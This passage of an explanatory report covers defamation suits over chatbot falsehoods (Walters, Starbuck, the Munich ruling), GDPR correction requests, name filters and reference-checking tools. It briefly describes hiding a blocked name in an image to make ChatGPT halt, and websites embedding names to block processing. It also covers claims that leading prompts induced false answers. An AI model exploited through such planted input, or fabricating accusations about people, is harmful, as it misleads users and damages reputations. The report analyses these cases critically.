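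That ruling decides much less than the one in Georgia. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether the claim could succeed if they were. Adams wrote that the court meant to convey "no agreement with the truth" of what Starbuck alleged. Delaware's standard is also easier to meet than the federal one, since a claim need only be conceivable, not plausible. Google accepted, for this motion only, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide whether it can.

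Walters's case had also survived a motion to dismiss. The Gwinnett County Superior Court denied the motion in January 2024 without giving reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*), and Walters lost 16 months later.

### Whether anyone believed the answers

Riehl was unusually hard to deceive. He sat on the foundation's board and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. It had told him that it could not open the link he gave it, according to an account of the ruling by AEI, a Washington think tank. ChatGPT's training data also ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl doubted the answer at once and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

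Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact without checking it. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge added that the answer had no defamatory meaning as a matter of law because Riehl did not believe it.

This reasoning protects OpenAI less than it might seem to, because few readers are in Riehl's position. An employer who has never heard of Walters and asks a chatbot about him would not have Riehl's board membership to draw on. Lambert points out in *Defamation in the AI Age* (2025) that the outcome could differ if the reader believed the answer, if many people received it, or if the claimant had warned the company.

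Google cited the Georgia ruling against Starbuck, who had not named anyone who read the 22 answers. Adams gave two reasons why the ruling did not apply. First, Delaware requires only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not proof that a reader believed it. Second, Cason had evidence of what Riehl knew and saw, while Starbuck had not yet had a chance to collect any. Requiring those details now would force him to investigate before the law lets him.

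Starbuck alleges that the answers reached his children and colleagues. He also says that two people approached him in 2025, one asking about assault allegations and the other believing that he had joined the Capitol riot. Adams accepted this as enough for now. At the hearing, Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that the two would eventually have to give their names and testify, and called this "probably our problem at that stage".

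Publication is harder to prove for a chatbot's answer than for a newspaper article. Every reader of the newspaper gets the same article, but a chatbot composes a new answer each time. An answer that only the claimant has seen is not legally published. Adams compared Starbuck's claim to cases about mass publication, in which nobody expects a claimant to describe how each reader came across the statement. The comparison works only if other people received much the same false statements. Google's records might show whether they did.

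### What a warning is worth

In the Georgia case, Cason found that a reader like Riehl would not take the answer as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings. She also treated the warnings as evidence that OpenAI had not acted recklessly. OpenAI had tried to use them earlier, in its motion to dismiss, but failed. The motion cited the company's terms of use, which warn that ChatGPT "hallucinates", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024).

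According to Eric Goldman's blog, if such warnings are always enough, this type of lawsuit is moot, because every major chatbot carries one. Judge Adams did not rule that they are. Google asked Adams to accept the wording of its warnings without formal proof, and Adams refused because nothing in the record showed how prominent they were in 2025 or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Google also could not cite any case on how a general warning affects a claim that the company lied on purpose.

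A German court has rejected a similar defence. In early 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to searches for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond, and people who ran those searches got an AI-written summary. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* quotes the summary as answering "Yes" and describing the company as known for "dubious business practices". The summary had confused the publishers with other companies. A search on 10 February, after the publishers had sent Google a formal legal warning, still produced a similar answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

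On 28 May 2026, the Munich court rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. According to Connor in Deutsche Welle, the court found that the summary was "a self-contained statement" and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that the court ordered Google to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. UTS (2026), an Australian university, describes the ruling as preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

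The Munich case concerned a search page, where the summary appears above ordinary results and people may not think of it as a chatbot's guess. The publishers also sought an injunction, which in Germany does not require proof of fault. An American court would still have to consider what the people at Google knew before awarding damages to a public figure. But the Munich court seems right about what a reader can learn from a warning. "This tool can make mistakes" applies equally to every sentence the tool produces, so it gives the reader no reason to doubt one sentence more than another.

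### What the company knew

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes produce falsehoods. Cason answered that this would make a company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable company would have done and how OpenAI fell short, and he offered none.

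Walters also could not prove actual malice, which Cason required because he was a well-known commentator on gun rights. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce hallucinations, and Walters called no expert to dispute this. A post on Eric Goldman's blog expresses doubt that the industry standard is a good test here, because OpenAI is large enough to set the standard it would be judged by.

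Starbuck says he told Google about specific mistakes its chatbot had made, which would mean Google knew more than that the chatbot makes mistakes in general. This is the most important difference between his case and Walters's.

| Date | Event, according to Starbuck |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Starbuck posts on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, is spreading lies about him, and tags Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacts him the same day. |
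| 22 February 2024 | He posts again and tags a senior director in Google's AI division, who then follows him on X. |
| 24 February 2024 | The employee writes that she tried to help, failed, and has resigned. |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | Google's legal department receives two letters from him. |
| 14–27 August 2025 | Google's AI tools produce 17 of the 22 answers. |
| 9 September–17 October 2025 | They produce the other five. |
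| 22 October 2025 | Starbuck sues. |

Neither side gave the court the two letters, so Judge Adams did not know what was in them. Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same false claims and reached the people responsible for the chatbot's answers, and that those people might have failed to act when they could have. If Starbuck proves all of that, he has evidence of actual malice.

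Google replied that the letters had gone to lawyers and not to engineers. The objection matters because someone responsible for the publication must have acted with actual malice, and it is not enough that others in the company had the information. Adams declined to rule, without evidence, that the legal department had no such responsibility. Adams did not disregard the posts on X either, although they concerned Bard and older falsehoods, because Google had merged Bard into Gemini, its newer chatbot.

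The letters' value as evidence will depend on their content and timing. Most of the answers came within about two weeks of the second letter, and a large company could reasonably need that long to investigate. The answers from October are better evidence of inaction. The claim about the Capitol riot appears four times between 15 and 27 August, so a letter that mentioned it would have given Google clear notice of a recurring error. But on 17 October the chatbot produced a story about Starbuck shooting a man in the leg, which nobody at Google could have foreseen from a letter about the riot. For that story, Starbuck would have to argue that once a company knows its chatbot keeps inventing crimes for one man, it should address all the chatbot's answers about him.

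Adams also counted the chatbot's invented sources in Starbuck's favour, since courts have treated fabrication as a sign of actual malice. That inference makes sense for a human reporter, who must know that they made up a source, but a language model can invent one without any employee knowing. The invented sources may be stronger evidence if Starbuck told Google about them and they kept appearing.

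### Harm

Walters admitted under oath in a pretrial deposition that the false answer had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual damage. The law sometimes presumes damage from serious accusations, but his admission rebutted that presumption. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Google argued that Starbuck's claim fell under the law of Tennessee, where he lives and where courts do not presume damage. Adams found that the claim could proceed under Tennessee law anyway, because the state accepts emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck says that the FBI is investigating death threats against him and that he fears someone who believes the accusations will attack him or his family. He will still have to show that the chatbot's answers caused the distress, which may be difficult for a public activist who has other enemies.

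### The chatbot's "admissions"

Starbuck's *Complaint* uses the chatbots' own answers as evidence. It quotes one chatbot as saying that it had given false information about him to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users", a number Starbuck uses to prove publication. To prove actual malice, he quotes an answer claiming that Google had built a "deliberate, engineered bias" into its AI against people with whom Google's executives disagree politically.

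Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust the chatbot on these two points, though most of his case is that it routinely produces falsehoods about him. Google also suggested that manipulative questions had produced the answer about bias.

Adams declined to throw out either answer. To reject them, the judge would have had to assume that the chatbot was wrong, and at this stage a court draws such inferences in the claimant's favor. The AI might have tracked its users and counted them correctly, and it might have been able to examine its own design. "Sensational as that theory may be", Adams wrote, the court would not disregard it before seeing any evidence. Calvert (2026) sums up the same theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* as a chatbot that allegedly "rats out its maker".

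Both answers are nearly worthless as evidence of what happened. A chatbot normally cannot look up its conversations with other users, so it could only guess at the number. According to the complaint, Bard answered in 2023 that Google had "acknowledged the error and apologized to Starbuck", but Starbuck says Google had done neither. If Bard could invent an apology from Google, a later Google chatbot could invent a count of users or a confession of bias.

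The number also looks too large. In 2025 Google put Gemini's monthly users at more than 400 million. For comparison, 2.8 million people would be about one for every 140 of those users, which is a lot to have asked about one activist, even over two years and across several products. The number's seven exact digits do not make it more credible, because a language model can produce a precise number as easily as a round one.

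The case can now move to discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant records, so Starbuck may not need these answers for long. Google's logs, if Google kept them, would be far better evidence of how many people received the false claims, and its internal messages and training documents would be better evidence of any deliberate bias.

### The journalists who did not sue

When users asked for sources, the chatbots invented those too. In 2023 Bard listed two books and articles in the Daily Beast and The New York Times, none of which existed. In August 2025 Gemma, another Google chatbot, named the journalist Yashar Ali as the first to report the sexual assault allegations, in New York Magazine. It also cited nonexistent articles in Rolling Stone, Mediaite and other outlets. Starbuck says some of these inventions carried the names of real journalists.

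Each invented article therefore harmed both its subject and its supposed author. Starbuck appeared to have been accused of serious crimes, and Ali, one of the named authors, appeared to have published the accusations. The articles came with web addresses, and Mediaite's *Lawsuit Accuses Google's AI of Fabricating News Articles That Never Existed* quotes Starbuck as saying that the only way to discover they were fake was to click on the links. Mediaite, one of the outlets credited with the articles, responded with a news story, while Starbuck went to court.

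A reporter credited with an invented article has a weaker defamation claim than the article's subject, partly because journalists are supposed to report scandals. Readers who believe the article will think badly of Starbuck but may well admire the reporter. Those who discover that the article does not exist will not blame the reporter. The reporter's reputation suffers only among people who think the article is real but the accusation is false, and there may be few of them, since the easiest way to find out that the accusation is false is to look for the article. Florence Ben-Oliel's position was different because readers had the printed article, and informed readers could see how ignorant it made her look.

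People falsely credited with an article are also less likely to find out about it than the person it describes. Starbuck asked chatbots about himself. A journalist who does the same will probably not see an invented article about Starbuck under their own name, because the chatbot produces it only when somebody asks about Starbuck.

Those who do find out may decide that a lawsuit is not worth it. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms in the Walters case, and a journalist who has lost no work can claim little in damages. A prominent journalist would probably also have to prove actual malice. Starbuck's letters might not help with that, because Google would not learn from a letter saying "I never assaulted anyone" that a particular reporter never wrote the story. Rights against false attribution are probably little help when no actual work exists.

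A chatbot can also falsely accuse journalists of the crimes they cover. In *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, Wang and Musser mention a court reporter who covered child abuse cases and whom a chatbot then accused of child molestation, presumably because the model had associated the reporter's byline with the crimes in the articles. That reporter could bring the same kind of claim as Starbuck, because the chatbot made a false accusation and did not just credit the reporter with a work they hadn't written.

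### Who should bear the risk

Chatbot makers argue that people know about hallucinations and can provoke them. PYMNTS quotes Google spokesperson José Castañeda as saying that the company discloses the problem and works to reduce it, but that "if you're creative enough" you can get a chatbot to say something misleading. In court, Google accused Starbuck of inducing the false answers (Gülen, 2025, *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case*).

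Some of the questions in the complaint look leading. Gemma gave the figure "at least 8 women" when someone asked how many victims Starbuck had, which assumes that there were some. But the complaint attributes other false answers to queries from a third party, and a person who has heard a rumour will naturally ask about it in a way that assumes it might be true, without necessarily meaning to trick the chatbot. The full conversations would show how much prompting each answer took. If a plain "Who is Robby Starbuck?" was enough to produce a false answer, Google's argument fails for that answer.

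According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, Castañeda also said the claims "mostly deal with" Bard's hallucinations, which Google had addressed in 2023. This seems inconsistent with the 22 answers, which are all from 2025. Google removed Gemma in November 2025, after Senator Marsha Blackburn accused it of spreading defamatory claims and fabricated news links, according to Abdullahi and Alleyne (2025).

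The makers' best argument, which Cason accepted, is that no company can yet build a language model that never makes a false statement about anyone, so a rule that punished every error would leave a company no lawful way to offer a chatbot, however hard it tried. Claimants reply that companies should not profit from tools people rely on while those harmed by the mistakes bear the losses. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that American courts should hold the companies accountable. Starbuck adds that people use chatbots because they assume the answers are accurate, and that the tools would be worthless if users had to check everything.

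The scale at which chatbots operate strengthens the claimants' case. A newspaper can print a correction for all its readers, but the people who received a chatbot's false answer are scattered, and there may be no way to tell them it was false. Scale also makes it impossible for a company to check each answer in advance.

Making liability depend on notice is a compromise between these positions, and Starbuck's case is strongest on this point. A company that has received a specific, well-supported complaint can no longer say it had no way of knowing, and expecting it to respond is far from strict liability. But people could also complain about true statements that embarrass them, and a cautious company might suppress those too. The approach would also do little for a named author who never hears about the invented article.

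### Suits that left little on record

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with about 200 employees, has the kind of evidence of harm that Walters lacked. It sued Google in March 2025 because Google's AI had shown people a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had cancelled their contracts after searching for the company on Google. If they testify to that, the company can show that readers believed the statement and that it lost money as a result. The case had not reached testimony when Lambert described it in October 2025, because the two sides were still disputing whether it belonged in state or federal court.

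Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million in 2023. Microsoft's search engine Bing, using ChatGPT, had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, and reported the other man's 18-year sentence as his. Some false quotations involve a similar error, crediting real words to the wrong person. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration, and as of October 2025 the public docket did not show whether the arbitration had finished.

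Starbuck had also sued Meta, in April 2025, over a chatbot's claim that he took part in the Capitol riot. They settled in August. Carrier Management (2025) reports that he advised Meta on AI issues under the settlement. A company may settle to save legal fees or avoid handing over its records, so the settlement doesn't establish that Meta expected to lose.

Even in the Walters case, which produced a full ruling, the judge kept part of the evidence sealed for five months from November 2024. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) opened it after a law clinic at New York University applied, and neither Walters nor OpenAI objected.

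PPC Land counted at least six American defamation suits over AI-generated statements in about two years. That count is almost no guide to how often chatbots defame people, because someone has to notice the false answer, save a copy and find a lawyer. Those who do tend to be businesses or people with a public following. A case that ends before discovery also leaves no tested evidence of how many users received a false statement, or of what the company did about earlier complaints.

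American courts appear to have issued no further rulings on whether a chatbot maker is liable for defamation between August and early December 2026. Neither the complaint nor the court's opinion includes the contents of Starbuck's two letters, which could matter more to his case than anything a chatbot has "admitted".

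## Correction requests, output filters and reference checks

Robby Starbuck is suing for damages, but many people credited with an invented article would be content if the chatbot stopped producing it. In the European Union, they have a right to ask for that. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. The statement that a professor wrote an article is information about the professor, even if the article has no text and the credit harms nobody. The law therefore seems to cover the invented titles that libel and false-attribution claims mostly miss.

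### The right to a correction

Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 15 lets them ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from.

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb tested these rules on ChatGPT with a date of birth. Its *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that this was impossible. It could block data in answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. Such a block would serve a writer badly, since it would hide the real books along with the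 invented one.

noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024. According to the case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the authority tried to get the two sides to settle, and OpenAI sent the complainant an answer about his data that noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone. By January 2025 it was with the Data Protection Commission in Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed the complaint as pending in October 2026.

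In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint, in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. But it got his home town and the number and sex of his children right, and noyb's complaint says it also came close to the real age gap between his sons. Such details make the story easier to believe. When Holmen complained to OpenAI himself, he got a template answer.

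In its complaint, noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false answer and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office mostly does sales and decisions about ChatGPT are made in the United States, but Ireland took the lead. noyb listed the case as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

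Italy's data protection authority acted faster, fining OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The Court of Rome annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged breaches, which included a failure to report a data leak.

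No European data protection authority appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot maker must correct a false statement about a person. By contrast, the Munich publishers who took Google to court obtained an order less than four months after the search that still produced the false claims.

### What OpenAI and Google offer

OpenAI has a form for removing personal data from ChatGPT's answers, which is open to people without an account. They have to supply proof of identity, links to the relevant chats and precise reasons why the information is wrong, excessive or out of date. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* says that the company judges accuracy from what the requester sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". Its example of an authoritative source is a court decision.

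Few writers have a court decision that they did not write something, and a letter from the supposed publisher is probably the best substitute. OpenAI is also more likely to leave information in place if it concerns someone's professional role, as a list of publications does. That should not matter when the publication is clearly invented, but it could when OpenAI cannot tell whether it is.

The form offers removal. People can also request a correction, which OpenAI considers "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models", according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026). This is less definite than the right to correction in Article 16 of the GDPR. OpenAI also tells users in the policy not to rely on the factual accuracy of the output. In its complaint, noyb treats a similar warning as an admission that the model cannot comply with the GDPR.

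Google tells people covered by the GDPR and similar laws that they may have the right to request correction of inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) directs them to a request form in Google's help centre or to the "Report legal issue" option in the menu below each answer. The menu option suits people who see the false answer. Named authors, such as the reporters whose names a chatbot attached to the Starbuck fabrications, seldom see it and would have to get a link or a copy from whoever received it.

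The only published numbers come from OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), which counts 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024. OpenAI completed 98.6% of them at least in part, in less than 72 hours on average. But most of these requests may have had nothing to do with false answers. OpenAI does not separate requests about false answers from requests to change, say, the email address on an account, and its example of a reason for refusal is that it could not verify the account.

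### Why a model has no entry to correct

A language model generates text from billions of numerical parameters and has no entry for each writer that could be corrected like a library's catalogue card. The parameters that produce an invented title for one reporter also help produce real titles for other people.

OpenAI has described a similar problem with its training data. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns someone in the Netherlands who had asked for a copy of all their personal data in the training data. OpenAI replied that it does not link the information to particular identities and has no search-engine-style index for finding everything about one person. It could search for exact identifiers, so it searched for the person's email address and found nothing. It also offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The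 complainant did not answer the regulator's last letter, and the regulator treated the case as resolved.

An offer to filter titles out of the training data would not help a named author much, because an invented title is usually not in the data. Removing the real titles could make matters worse, since the model might still learn the name from other people's articles while learning less about what the person wrote.

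Fine-tuning, which noyb requested for Holmen, might not solve the problem either. A developer could train a model to stop naming "Education governance and datafication" when someone asks what Ben Williamson has written. The model might still produce the title when someone asks for articles on data in schools, because that question doesn't mention him. To be confident of a fix, the developer would have to test many differently worded questions and check that the training had not damaged answers about other people.

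A fix of this kind may disappear with the next model, because developers train new models on new collections of text, and adjustments to the old model's parameters do not carry over unless someone repeats them. Starbuck first complained about Bard, and the answers in his lawsuit came from Google's later tools. An update can also stop a false answer by accident. ChatGPT no longer produces the murder story about Holmen, and heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributes this to the chatbot's access to web search. If that is right, OpenAI has not corrected anything about Holmen in the model, and the story could return when ChatGPT answers without searching.

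### Name filters

A company can also block certain words from the output without changing the model. In late November 2024 people noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that this happened even when they asked it to read "reyam divad" backwards, and that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) adds Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

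Ars Technica attributed this to a name filter, a fixed rule that checks the model's output before the user sees it. The names caused no problems in the version of the model that OpenAI sells to software developers, so any app built on that version could still produce whatever the filter was meant to block.

Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct, was probably the first on the list. ChatGPT had generated claims that he went to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley had complained publicly that ChatGPT generated a sexual harassment accusation against him, with a citation to a Washington Post article that did not exist. He told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* links the block on Scorza to a deletion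 request under the GDPR. The reason for Zittrain's inclusion is less clear. Mark Walters sued OpenAI, but ChatGPT could still output his name, so a lawsuit was evidently not enough to get a name blocked.

OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" within days. It told The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". A later statement, which Mind Matters quotes from another report, refers to internal privacy tools and says that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI did not explain why the other names were blocked. For *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, The Independent asked ChatGPT. It had no way of knowing the reason, so its suggestions of privacy concerns, biased data and incomplete datasets were also guesses.

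A name filter stops a chatbot from crediting someone with an invented article if the answer contains the name in the blocked form, though a reference list that gives "Zittrain, J." might get through. It also blocks every true statement that contains the name in that form. Someone who asked about Hood could no longer learn from ChatGPT that he was the whistleblower. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain directs, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT also broke down on any question to which his name was the answer. A filter that was supposed to protect him would thus have kept his real work from a student looking for sources on internet governance.

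The filter causes problems for other people with the same name too. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. The filter also gave strangers a way to interfere with ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, who works on prompts at Scale AI, hid the name in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website could have kept ChatGPT from processing its pages by including one of the names.

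It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses such filters. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT several times in April 2025 who Jonathan Turley was, and each time ChatGPT could not produce a response. There seems to be no later dated test on record. OpenAI now promises to keep certain information out of answers when it grants a removal request, which suggests some filtering, but it does not say whether it can remove one false statement and leave the rest.

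### Preventing false references

The simplest prevention is for the model to admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues, who blame the usual tests for rewarding guesses, propose telling the model how confident it has to be and setting the penalty to match. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the required confidence. A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect

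$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. If $t$ is 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A guess at a dissertation title with a one percent chance of being right would then have an expected score of about −8.9.

A model that declines to answer unless its confidence is fairly high will also leave out real works by little-known writers, because its confidence is lowest for those works.

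Search tools built for academic work keep the model from writing references at all. In one design Tay describes, a database gives every passage a unique code. When a user asks a question, the tool retrieves relevant passages with their codes, and the model writes an answer that cites only the codes. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then checks that each code belongs to a retrieved passage, so a code the model made up won't match. The program replaces each matching code with the authors, title and journal stored in the database.

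This should all but eliminate invented titles, and measurements so far support this. In 2026 Tay checked 100 references from such tools, including Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, and found that they almost never cite works that do not exist. A sample of 100 is too small to show exactly how rare invented references are, because even if a tool invented 3% of its references, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none. The tools still copy mistakes from their databases, such as a wrong year, and sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support.

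Chatbots that search the open web have no closed collection to check references against, and a page that cites an invented article can mislead them, as one misled ChatGPT in Tay's test. They could instead look references up in a bibliographic database such as Crossref or PubMed. Tay is unsure whether they can learn to treat a recent journal article as suspect, as a librarian would, when it appears only in other people's reference lists.

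None of these designs protects people from invented quotations. Lisa Feldman Barrett's book exists, so a tool that checked only the reference would have approved the two false quotations attributed to it in Steven Rosenbaum's manuscript. Searching the book for the exact words would have caught both. A program can do this easily if it has the book's text.

### What a reference check catches and what it gets wrong

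Journals mostly have to check references that someone else has already produced. According to Tay, the automatic tools some journals use tend to check the formatting and whether the DOI works, so a nonexistent paper without a DOI would pass. Better tools search for the title. But Chris Graf, research integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that authors format references in many ways and often omit the DOI, and that simple tools wrongly flag real works.

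In a hypothetical example, a journal checks 1,000 references, of which 50 are invented. Its tool catches 90% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 4% of the 950 real ones.

| | Invented | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| Passed | 5 | 912 | 917 |

The tool reduces the share of invented references from one in 20 before the check to about one in 183 among those that pass. But only 54% of the 83 flagged references are invented, so a journal that automatically rejected everything the tool flagged would be wrong nearly half the time.

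In most journals the result would be worse, because invented references are much rarer than one in 20. Zhao and colleagues' estimates for three of their four collections were below 0.4%. If four references in 1,000 are invented, the same tool catches three or four of them but also flags about 40 real ones, so only about one flag in 12 is correct. If the errors are independent, an author with 50 real references would have an 87% chance of having at least one flagged.

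A person therefore has to check the flagged references. At five minutes each, the 83 flagged in the example would take about seven hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. Nature's journalists also manually checked the publications that Grounded AI's tool rated riskiest.

The errors will affect some writers more than others. A tool is most likely to miss works that are old, local, in another language or without a DOI, and to flag them as inventions. An editor could strike out real articles by someone who published mainly in regional journals, yet let through an invented one with a plausible title. Checks should compare the authors as well as the title, or they would approve a real article credited to the wrong people, like the one on human fat cells.

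### Which records can prove that a work does not exist

A named author who disputes a reference has to search for a work that may not exist. The earlier calculation with archives of different sizes showed that a failed search is weaker evidence of fabrication when the record is less complete.

| Record | What it holds | If the disputed work is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's archive | Everything the publisher issued, if it also records deletions | Strong evidence against a work credited to that publisher |
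| DOI records | Works whose publishers registered a DOI | Strong if the reference gives a DOI, weak if it does not |
| ORCID list | Works that a researcher, or someone with the researcher's permission, has added | Almost none |
| Signed publications | Works the author has marked with a digital signature | Weak, unless the author signs everything |

The publisher's archive is usually the best place to check a reference, because the reference names a journal or newspaper, often with a volume and page. The page range can hold only one article, so finding a different article on those pages refutes the reference as written. It does not prove that the named author never wrote anything similar for another publisher.

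A DOI works in much the same way. If the DOI in a reference leads to an error page or another article, something is wrong with the reference. But many books, newspaper articles and older papers have never had a DOI, so failing to find one for a title proves little. A reference with a bad DOI may also point to a real work. The DOI in the reference that puzzled Guillaume Cabanac did not lead to his preprint, although the preprint existed.

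ORCID gives each researcher a permanent number to distinguish them from others with the same name, and each number has a list of works attached. The list can help show that a work is real, but a work's absence is poor evidence that it was fabricated, because researchers forget to update their lists and could leave out a paper they regret. A list published before the dispute began is more convincing than one drawn up afterwards.

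Digital signatures are similarly one-sided. A writer can sign a file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the key's holder signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A signature is excellent proof of authorship, but a missing signature is weak evidence that the writer didn't write an article, since they could have left it off in order to disown the article later. Signatures would help more if a newspaper signed everything it published, because readers could then be suspicious of any unsigned article under its name. They would not help Emily Bell, because nobody signs what they say on a podcast.

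### Journal corrections and arXiv's ban

When an invented reference has appeared in a journal, the journal can publish a correction or retract the paper. The replacement references may also be doubtful, as happened with the paper in which Jessica Waite, the Sheffield librarian, found 12 nonexistent references. Its author told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong draft, and she sent a new list of 21 sources, but the site could verify only four. All 25 sources on a third list appeared to be real. She said the article's claims remained unchanged.

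If the journal had printed the second list, it would have replaced one set of fabricated attributions with another. So journals need to check corrected references as carefully as the original ones. The third list removed the fabricated attributions, but it replaced nearly all the sources while keeping every claim, which leaves readers unsure what the claims were originally based on. The reported process did not include notifying the people named in the invented references.

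The preprint server arXiv has started to punish authors instead. Economist Writing Every Day reports that on 14 May 2026 the moderator Thomas Dietterich announced penalties for papers with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and comments that the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. All listed authors face a one-year ban, after which arXiv will accept their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has done so. Dietterich reasons that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

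The high threshold is justified. In the example above, a ban based on the tool's flags alone would often have punished people for citing real works. Even when a reference certainly does not exist, the authors may have copied it from another paper. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as requiring evidence of "hallucinatory AI generation", which a copied reference alone would not supply. A comment addressed to the user is much better evidence.

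Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's one-year ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Their doubts seem justified, because many invented references got past arXiv's moderators before the announcement. The ban may still deter people, since losing access to arXiv for a year is serious in physics or computer science and checking a reference list takes an afternoon.

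The rule that all listed authors are responsible could also hurt the wrong person. Someone could submit a machine-written paper and list a well-known researcher as co-author without asking. If the paper contained invented references, the researcher would have to convince arXiv that they had never agreed to be a co-author.

### Copies elsewhere, and authors who are not sure

| Remedy | Copies already published elsewhere | Whether the named author must be certain |
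|---|---|---|
| Request to a chatbot maker | Not affected | In practice yes, because it needs precise reasons and evidence |
| Name filter | Not affected | No, because it blocks real and invented works alike |
| Check before display | Not affected | No |
| Journal correction | Changes only that journal's paper | No, because anyone can show that the reference is false |
| arXiv's ban | Not affected | No |
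| Request to a website that carries a copy | Changes only that website | Usually |

OpenAI states that removing information from ChatGPT's answers does not remove it from search engines or other websites. The Google Scholar entry for an invented article would probably also remain after one of the papers citing it was corrected. A named author has to write to each publisher separately. Data protection law can also help, as it did for Mark Sableman, because it applies to websites as well as chatbot makers.

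noyb's complaint for Holmen asks for something with a wider reach. It wants the authority to restrict OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation and have the company notify everyone who received the false answer. OpenAI could presumably send a message to people who were logged in, if it still has their chats. It could not reach anyone to whom they had passed the answer on.

An author who is unsure whether they wrote an article is safer writing to the supposed publisher first and asking for the text, because OpenAI's form requires an explanation of why the information is wrong. Whether or not they wrote it, the author can honestly say, "I have no record of this article and cannot find it in your archive. Can you send me a copy?" If the publisher confirms that it never ran the piece, the author can send that answer to the chatbot maker as evidence.
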